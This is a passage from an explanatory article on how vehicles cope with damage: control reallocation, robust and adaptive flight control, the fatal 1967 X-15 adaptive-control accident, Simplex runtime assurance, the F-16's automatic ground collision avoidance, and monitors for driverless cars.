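The same idea applies to the parts that move a vehicle. Engineers call it *control reallocation*. Suppose an aircraft's elevator, the surface that pitches its nose up or down, has four segments. Each produces one unit of turning force per degree of movement, and the autopilot needs eight units:

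total = segment 1 + segment 2 + segment 3 + segment 4

Normally each of the four segments moves 2 degrees, for a total of eight units. If one jams at 4 degrees in the wrong direction, it contributes minus four units, so the other three must move 4 degrees each to supply twelve. Without information about the jam, the software would keep commanding 2 degrees and produce only two units in total. The uneven forces may also roll the aircraft, so real software has to balance forces in several directions at once. *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, describes a NASA F/A-18 jet whose software calculates commands for ten control surfaces together.

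Reallocation stops working when the remaining parts reach their limits. A quadcopter that loses a whole propeller has no spare rotor, so it has to give up holding a steady heading. If the front-left propeller comes off, the rear-right one tips the drone over unless the software slows it sharply or stops it. The other two rotors then have to carry nearly all the weight. They turn in the same direction, so little or nothing cancels the twist they put on the body, and the drone spins.

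The software stops controlling the drone's heading and uses the spin to steer. As the drone spins, the line between the two working rotors points in every direction in turn. By speeding up one rotor and slowing the other at the right moment in each turn, the software can tilt the drone in the direction it needs to go. The flight tests with a stopped motor described earlier show that a drone can follow a path this way.

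The drone also needs enough thrust. The 2-kilogram drone in the section on failed parts weighs 19.6 newtons, and each of its rotors can produce at most 9.8 newtons of thrust. Two rotors at full power would exactly support it, leaving no thrust for tilting or climbing. This drone could at best control its descent, while one with rotors twice as strong could fly on to a landing site.

### Control that works without a diagnosis

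A controller can sometimes cope with damage without any change at all. Feedback compares what the vehicle is doing with what the autopilot wants and corrects the difference. In a simple case:

share of the command achieved = (effect × gain) ÷ (1 + effect × gain)

The *gain* sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error, and the *effect* is how strongly the vehicle responds to the controls. With an effect of 1 and a gain of 9, the vehicle achieves 90 percent of the command. If damage halves the effect, it still achieves 82 percent, whereas without feedback its response would fall by half.

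Engineers call a controller *robust* if it keeps working across a planned range of such changes. It needs no diagnosis, so it loses no time, but its settings are a compromise. For example, a higher gain makes the vehicle less sensitive to damage but usually makes the controller less tolerant of delays.

*Adaptive control* changes the controller's settings during operation. In *model-reference adaptive control*, software simulates how a healthy vehicle would respond to each command and compares that with the real vehicle's response. The difference is called the *tracking error*.

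Take an aircraft that a pilot or autopilot has commanded to roll at 10 degrees per second. The reference model is:

change in desired roll rate per second = 2 × command − 2 × desired roll rate

This settles at 10 degrees per second, as it should. Damage then halves the effect of the controls on the real aircraft:

change in actual roll rate per second = 1 × gain × command − 2 × actual roll rate

With the gain still at 1, the roll rate would drop to 5. The update rule raises the gain as long as the aircraft falls short:

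change in gain per second = −0.01 × tracking error × command

The error is negative when the aircraft rolls too slowly, so the gain rises:

| Seconds after damage | Actual roll rate (degrees per second) | Tracking error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6.3 | −3.7 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 7.3 | −2.7 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 9.3 | −0.7 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 9.9 | −0.1 | 1.98 |

The gain approaches 2, the value that exactly makes up for the controls losing half their effect. The software never identifies this loss or its cause. Ice or a broken control surface could lead to the same correction.

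The rule in this example works only under certain conditions. The gain does not change when the command is zero, so the software learns only while the aircraft is maneuvering. A gain of 2 helps only if the control surface can move twice as far. If damage reversed the effect of the controls, raising the gain would make the error grow.

### Adaptive control in flight

In 2010, NASA compared nine control laws on a remotely piloted jet, a 5.5 percent scale model of an airliner. *A Piloted Evaluation of Damage Accommodating Flight Control*, by Cunningham, Cox and colleagues, describes the tests. A pilot on the ground flew a simulated landing approach at a safe altitude, starting 100 feet to the left of the correct path and 100 feet too high. The team used some of the control surfaces to make the aircraft behave as if it were damaged. In one condition it lost its natural tendency to steady itself,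 and in a worse one it was unstable. Both conditions also halved the effect of the elevator.

The pilot rated each flight on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is excellent and 10 means losing control. In a separate test, the team added a growing delay to the controls until the aircraft began to oscillate out of control:

| Control law | Undamaged | Steadying tendency lost | Unstable | Delay at loss of stability |
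|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, composite model-reference | 4 | 4 | 7 | 65 ms |
| Adaptive, L1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 105 ms |
| Adaptive, derivative-free model-reference | 4 | 6 | 9 | 105 ms |
| Fixed, robust (H-infinity) | 3 | 5 | 10 | 185 ms |
| Fixed, optimal, also controls thrust | 5 | 7 | 10 | 110 ms |
| Fixed, optimal, with an integral term | 4 | 7 | 9 | 70 ms |
| Fixed, optimal | 4 | 7 | 9 | 200 ms |
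| Fixed, simple stability aid | 3 | 8 | 10 | over 200 ms |
| No feedback | 4 | 10 | not tried | not applicable |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the adaptive laws gave the greatest overall benefit. But having any kind of feedback made a larger difference than adaptation. Without feedback, the pilot lost control as soon as the milder fault began. Under that fault, the H-infinity controller, which does not adapt, did as well as one adaptive law and better than another. However, the pilot lost control when using it once the aircraft became unstable.

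One pilot gave all the ratings, and the weather varied between flights. The fairest comparison is between two controllers from the same designers, which the pilot flew on one very smooth flight. The derivative-free adaptive law scored 6 and 9 with the two faults, and the fixed optimal law scored 7 and 9, so adaptation improved the rating by one point with the first fault and made no difference with the second. In another team's pair, the composite adaptive law beat the fixed law by 3 points with the first fault and 2 with the second, but the pilot flew the fixed law in rougher air.

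The team also tried locking one side of the elevator in place, but dropped this fault from the comparison. The feedback controllers compensated so well that the pilot could not tell when the fault occurred. Such good control can hide damage, as it can hide ice, from anyone who watches only the flight path.

The tests on the full-size F/A-18 suggest why adaptation helps with some faults and not others. Schaefer and colleagues added three adaptive controllers of increasing complexity to a fixed one. Pilots tried to keep a mark on their display lined up with another jet's wingtip. The first fault made sideways stick movements pitch the nose as well.

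The two simpler adaptive controllers could not directly cancel this unwanted pitching. In pitch, they could do little except increase the jet's resistance to pitching, which also made it less responsive. The most complex controller had an extra term that could oppose the unwanted motion directly. With it, all three pilots gave the damaged jet the same ratings on this task as the undamaged one. An adaptive controller therefore doesn't need a diagnosis, but its designers still have to give it something to adjust that can counteract the fault.

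With the second fault, a frozen left stabilator (the jet's moving tail surface), two pilots saw no consistent improvement. The fixed controller already coped fairly well. One pilot gave all four controllers the same rating, and the other rated the middle adaptive version worse than the simplest because its settings kept shifting. All three adaptive controllers sharply reduced the second pilot's tracking error in roll, but that pilot did not find the jet easier to fly overall.

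In both sets of tests, a pilot adapted along with the software. The ratings measure how much work the pilot had to do, so they are only indirect evidence of how well an aircraft with no pilot would land.

### Learning a new way to move

A robot that has lost a leg may need a completely different gait, which it cannot get by adjusting a few controller gains. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, Cully and colleagues (2015) prepared a six-legged robot for such damage by giving it a large store of alternative gaits.

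Before the robot walked, a computer searched in simulation for gaits that worked on an undamaged robot. It sorted them by the fraction of time each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest of each kind. This produced a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

When damage slows the robot, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures its actual speed. The software then revises its predictions, changing those for similar gaits most and those for very different gaits hardly at all. The robot repeats this until a gait it has tried reaches at least 90 percent of the highest speed in the revised predictions.

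Suppose the map predicts 0.30 meters per second for gait A, 0.29 for gait B, and 0.25 for gait C, which hardly uses the left middle leg. With that leg broken, the robot tries gait A and reaches only 0.05. Because B is similar to A, the software cuts its prediction for B to 0.10, but it lowers its prediction for C only to 0.23. The robot tries C next and reaches 0.22. If no other gait has a prediction above 0.23, the search ends after two trials without testing B.

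Cully and colleagues tried five kinds of damage on the real robot. They shortened a leg, cut the power to a leg, removed one leg, removed two, and fitted a leg with a makeshift repair. The robot found a working gait in less than two minutes. The method also worked on a robot arm with joints damaged in 14 ways.

The software needs only a measure of how well the robot is moving, not a diagnosis of the damage. But a map made for a healthy robot has to include a way of moving that still works on the damaged one, and the robot must be able to survive failed trials. That is harder for a drone, which may crash and be unable to try again, than for a walking robot, which may only stumble.

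Newer learned controllers can adjust as they move, without stopping to search. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a single neural network trained in simulation on many different randomly generated robots. The network infers how the body now responds from a long record of recent movements. It controlled real legged and wheeled robots that were not in its training, and it handled added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases, it did better after a fall because its record included the earlier attempt. Training on many bodies widens the range of damage that a network can handle, but designers still set that range when they generate the robots.

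### Which change suits which problem?

The options differ in how fast they work, what the machine must know first, and which faults they can cover:

| What changes | Time needed | Diagnosis needed | Faults covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Seconds or longer | Remaining ability, not the cause | Any that leave the machine able to do something useful |
| Route | Seconds | Remaining ability and any new restrictions | Any that leave a safe destination within reach |
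| Sensors relied on | A fraction of a second, once the fault is known | Which sensor is wrong | Those that spare an independent substitute |
| Sharing of work | A fraction of a second, once the fault is known | Which part has failed, and how | Those that leave enough force in the other parts |
| Nothing (robust control) | None | None | Those within the designers' margin |
| Control law (adaptive) | Often seconds | None | Those that an adjustable term can counteract |
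| Learned behavior, by trial | Up to about two minutes in Cully and colleagues' tests | None, only a measure of performance | Those for which a stored behavior still works |

A machine can combine fast and slow responses, because the fast ones give the slow ones time to work. When a drone breaks a propeller tip, robust feedback has to hold it level first. Software can then identify the damaged rotor and limit the other three to match it. After that, a planner has to allow for the drone's weaker climb. A route over a tall building may no longer be safe, even though the drone is flying level again.

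## How can adaptation be kept from making matters worse?

On November 15, 1967, an adaptive control system shook an X-15 rocket plane apart less than half a minute after its pilot, Major Michael Adams, had recovered from a spin. Adams died. The plane was one of three X-15s that NASA and the US Air Force flew at extreme speeds and altitudes. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) describe the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

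The MH-96 control system on Adams's X-15 set the control gains automatically, whereas the pilot selected them on the other two X-15s. It raised each gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, and was designed to hold it there. This kept the gain as high as the air conditions allowed without measuring airspeed or air density. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights with the system and concludes that it was better than fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere. On the way back down, the system damped out unwanted motions earlier.

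Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence for the last flight:

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | Electrical arcing in an experiment disturbs the aircraft's systems |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 2 min 21 s | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | Adams switches to direct control of the steering thrusters |
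| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The X-15 leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The control surfaces begin to oscillate at full speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft starts to break up |

The arcing came from the motor of a wingtip probe. Managers had not required environmental tests for such equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. The MH-96 could not reliably distinguish electrical noise from real oscillation, so noise could make it lower the gain. The MH-96 also controlled the thrusters that steer the aircraft above the atmosphere. These now worked only intermittently while the X-15 drifted to the right.

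Adams's main attitude display had two modes, and he had switched it to the one that pilots seldom used. His later control movements suggest he was reading it as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers had seen their data turn erratic and had heard about the warning lights, but a minute before the spin they told him his heading was "real good". Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the original accident board recommended a heading indicator for the control room and medical screening of future pilots for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams's flying during the boost phase or the experimental maneuvers.

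After the spin, the X-15 fell into thicker air, where its control surfaces had much more effect. The gain needed to drop, but the MH-96 drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so the oscillation left no control available for either. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the resulting loads destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took direct control of the thrusters, and they think doing so would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble.

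### How adaptation goes wrong

Software that adapts to a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than software that does nothing. For example, the elevator from the previous section has four segments that each move 2 degrees to give a total of eight units of turning force. If a faulty sensor indicates that one segment has jammed at 4 degrees in the wrong direction, the software will move the other three to 4 degrees to compensate. But that segment is still working and still moves 2 degrees, so the total is 14 units instead of eight.

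*Oscillation* starts when corrections are too strong. Suppose that software corrects an error at regular steps:

next error = present error × (1 − effect × gain)

With an effect of 1 and a gain of 0.5, each correction halves the error. If the vehicle descends into air that makes its controls five times as effective but the gain stays at 0.5, an error of 1 degree becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.4, so a gain that was safe a few seconds earlier now makes each error larger than the last. On the X-15, slack in the control linkages delayed the drop in gain during descent, and NASA describes two flights on which saturated controls left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

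A controller can also go wrong by learning from too little information. Suppose it estimates the effect of a control surface by dividing the aircraft's response by the surface's movement. If the true effect is 1 and the measured response has a random error of 0.2, the estimate is off by about 4 percent for a 5-degree movement and about 200 percent for a 0.1-degree movement. The X-15 had a version of this problem in smooth flight. The aircraft barely moved, so there was no oscillation to measure. The gain then rose too high, and the next disturbance shook the controls.

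Engineers can limit how far and how fast a gain may change, and can stop the software from adapting when movements are too small to be informative. The X-15's engineers almost eliminated the shaking by slowing the devices that relayed the MH-96's commands, so that these devices moved only about as fast as the control surfaces could. They also made the gain drop faster. But none of these measures helps if the adaptive software fails in a way its designers did not foresee, and a busy pilot may not switch it off in time.

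### A switch to something simpler

*Runtime assurance* makes that switch automatic. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a complicated main controller runs the machine while a simple, thoroughly checked backup stands by. The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the aim as combining the backup's safety with the main controller's features.

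Engineers begin with the backup. They make it simple enough to analyze and test thoroughly, then work out its *safe region*, the set of conditions from which it can still bring the vehicle to safety. For a drone, this might be a set of combinations of height, speed and tilt. While the machine is running, the software repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
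2. A monitor predicts where the vehicle will be at the next check if it follows that command.
3. If that point is inside the safe region, the command goes through.
4. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while the vehicle is still inside the region.

The design works because the monitor always switches to the backup before the vehicle is in danger, while the backup can still recover. The main controller can therefore be a neural network or an adaptive controller that nobody can fully verify. Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, along with the model used to calculate the safe region.

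### The same brakes on ice

Much depends on that model, for example when a car approaches a stopped truck at 15 meters per second. The backup is to brake in a straight line, and the car's stopping distance is speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate), as in earlier examples.

Braking at 5 meters per second squared, the car needs 22.5 meters to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 1.5 meters between checks, so the backup has to take over when the gap falls to 24 meters. The car will then stop short of the truck, however wrong the main controller is.

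On ice, the car might brake at only 1 meter per second squared, and it would then need 112.5 meters to stop. The backup still takes over at 24 meters, so the car hits the truck at about 13 meters per second. The monitor, switch and brakes all work as specified, but the engineers wrongly treated the braking rate as a constant.

If the engineers assumed ice all the time, the backup would have to take over at 114 meters, and the car could hardly drive in a city. They could instead have the car estimate the road's grip and recalculate the safe region as the grip changes. A car that detects ice could keep the 24-meter limit by slowing to just under 7 meters per second. But the backup's reliability would then depend on how accurately the car estimates grip.

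Damage has the same effect as ice. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design may no longer work. They propose a version for software and physical failures that happen together. The drone in the section on failed parts can stop a descent of 10 meters per second within about 5 meters when undamaged, but it needs about 8.5 meters with one weak rotor. A backup that takes over only when the damaged drone is 6 meters above the ground will be too late.

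### The F-16's last-second pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies this principle with a human pilot as the main controller. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. A student pilot in the Arizona Air National Guard once passed out during a hard maneuver, and the system began recovering the jet before the student regained consciousness.

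Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which is probably an earlier count. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts three F-22s in addition to the 12 F-16s. None of these totals is clearly dated, so the current number may be higher. The US military is still extending the system's use. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes how it is being expanded and upgraded on the F-16, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit it to two more types of jet.

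Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up too readily would interfere with their work, and they might turn it off. Air Combat Command therefore requires the system to activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. The system can wait until the last moment because its pull-up is so strong. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 meters per second, and rolling level takes one second. Recovering then takes about 340 meters of height with a 5 g pull-up and about 980 meters with a 2 g one, so the stronger maneuver gives the pilot about five more seconds before the system has to act. A more capable backup enlarges the safe region, which reduces unnecessary interventions without making a crash more likely.

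The published totals count saves but not needless pull-ups, so they aren't enough to judge how well the system meets Air Combat Command's requirement. They are still good evidence that one well-chosen automatic response can save lives. But this case is favorable because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always right. Lockheed Martin also describes the problem as pilots flying *undamaged* aircraft into the ground, so the jet can usually perform the pull-up that the software expects.

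### Checking perception and the mission

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, applied runtime assurance to a car's perception software. They built two monitors and tested them on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German parking lot. One compares the objects detected by a camera network and a lidar network, but only within a zone around the car that depends on its speed and steering angle. The other checks for camera images unlike the training data.

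The team staged one scene for each monitor. In the first, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network did not classify it as a vehicle, and the mismatch triggered an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay in the road. The novelty monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, the car stopped, and the software recorded the scene. After the team retrained the network on that recording, it recognized the person and the monitor raised no alarm.

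Both stops were sensible, but two staged scenes are too few to give error rates, and recognizing a scene after training on it is an easy test. The design is also meant to exclude a network that the majority contradicts, but with only two networks there is no majority. When a scene is unfamiliar, the car is meant to switch to simpler software that finds objects by their size and shape in the lidar data. Aslam and colleagues did not test that switch. It would need careful testing, because their example of a shape rule treats pedestrians as cylinders, and a person lying down may not fit it.

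A machine can also avoid every collision and still fail at its task. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget ran out. They then gave it faulty commands, such as one that skipped a checkpoint. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would make either a crash or an unfinishable mission likely. The backup slows the car and keeps it in its lane. Each method had 108 runs:

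| Method | Missions completed | Runs in which it detected a mission fault | Average uses of backup per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Prediction, vehicle safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Collision-avoidance algorithm | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Mission check without prediction | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission check with prediction | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

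The safety-only methods could not detect these faults because they did not check the mission. The mission check without prediction detected faults in 41 percent of runs and used its backup far more often, yet the car completed no more missions than with no monitor, because it was usually too late to recover once a rule was broken. The predictive check raised completions to only 52 percent when it looked one step ahead, but to 72 percent when it looked four steps ahead. On runs without faults, the four-step version rejected 8 percent of good commands.

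Better detection would not have fixed most of the remaining failures. Tsai and Hariri analyzed 30 of them. The backup had activated in all 30 but was not enough, and detection was late or absent in only nine. Twenty-four involved a failure of basic vehicle safety, which the backup was meant to protect. Slowing down in lane does not help much in dense traffic, and it cannot provide a new route to a missed checkpoint. The result comes from a simple highway simulator, so the percentages would not apply to real roads.

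### What it costs to keep going

A machine can give up functions in stages instead of stopping at the first fault, an approach engineers call *graceful degradation*. A car that loses a camera might continue at lower speed and stop only if it loses another. Continuing takes more working equipment than stopping does, so designers have to build in that equipment beforehand.

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modeled this choice for a driverless car with 18 main components, eight of them sensors. After a fault, the car had to keep 70 percent of its normal perception to continue driving but only 50 percent to make a safe stop. When the car was required to keep driving after any sensor fault, the design failed in six cases. The worst was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars had failed. The design passed once the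 car was allowed to stop after its cameras, lidars or radars failed.

Ferreira and Fallahi then removed sensors one at a time. These removals caused 292 shortfalls in coverage if the car had to keep driving after sensor faults, but 73 if it only had to stop. They also calculated how much a cheaper design could save over the car's lifetime. The saving met or exceeded under 95 percent of their cost assumptions was 1.1 percent when three of the five kinds of sensor fault could end in a stop, and 2.2 percent when four could.

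These inputs are all invented, and Ferreira and Fallahi present them to demonstrate the method. The savings also leave out the costs of towing, interrupted trips and idle vehicles. The San Francisco blackout suggests that these costs can be large, especially when one event stops hundreds of cars, and that some of them fall on people who do not own the fleet. A manufacturer that counted only the cost of its own hardware would therefore tend to make its cars stop too often.

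### A short list or open-ended adaptation?

Safety standards generally require engineers to specify what a system should do and then show that it does so. Aslam and colleagues argue that the main standards for road vehicles assume complete specifications, which nobody can write for learned perception. Adaptive software poses a similar problem, because after an hour of flight the controller may have different settings from those the engineers tested.

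ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, uses runtime assurance for adaptive or learned controllers that conventional methods may be unable to verify. It calls such a controller a "complex function". Engineers concentrate their evidence on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions that keep the controller within safe limits. Following the standard can support an application for approval, but the regulator still decides. The standard establishes that the aircraft can survive if the adaptation fails, but not that the adaptation works.

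One argument for a small set of verified responses is that it needs less testing. Testing five fixed responses in 20 combinations of damage and weather takes 100 cases. An adaptive controller with three gains, each of which can settle at ten levels, has 1,000 possible settings, so testing it in the same 20 combinations takes 20,000 cases, not counting the different orders in which the gains can change. The F-16 shows how much a single response can achieve when it suits nearly every emergency of one kind.

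The argument for richer adaptation is that a short list may contain nothing that works, as in Tsai and Hariri's simulations. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, argue that adaptation has become much safer since 1967. They simulated the X-15 with an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The reconstructed MH-96 controller lost control, while a modern adaptive controller recovered and completed the maneuver. The modern design has a mathematical guarantee of stability that accounts for the limited travel of the control surfaces.

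Dydek and colleagues also claim that with such a controller all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe, which is too strong. They worked from radio transcripts instead of flight recordings, and they chose the 80 percent loss to stand in for the electrical fault. Their simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin, and it could not test whether he would have misread his display. Such a guarantee also holds only while its assumptions do, as with the car on ice. Still, the simulation is good evidence that the MH-96's failure was a fault of that design and not of adaptive control in general. NASA seems to agree, since *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive system for the agency's Space Launch System rocket that uses ideas from the X-15.

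Engineers can combine the two approaches by letting the software adapt only within limits they have tested. In the roll example from the previous section, the gain rose from 1 to 2 to make up for controls that had lost half their effect. If engineers cap the gain at 2.5, the aircraft can compensate fully as long as its controls keep at least 40 percent of their normal effect. If they keep only 25 percent, it will reach about 63 percent of the commanded roll rate. The cap also limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis, because a healthy aircraft would roll at most 2.5 times as fast as commanded, and engineers can test whether it survives that.

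A backup can guard against errors inside those limits, but only if it can fly the aircraft in its present condition. This is hardest to ensure after serious damage, which is also when adaptation is most useful. If the aircraft can no longer fly with its original control settings, switching back to them would cause the crash the backup is supposed to prevent. Engineers therefore need either a backup they have also tested on damaged aircraft or a monitor that can detect when switching would be worse than keeping the adaptive controller on.
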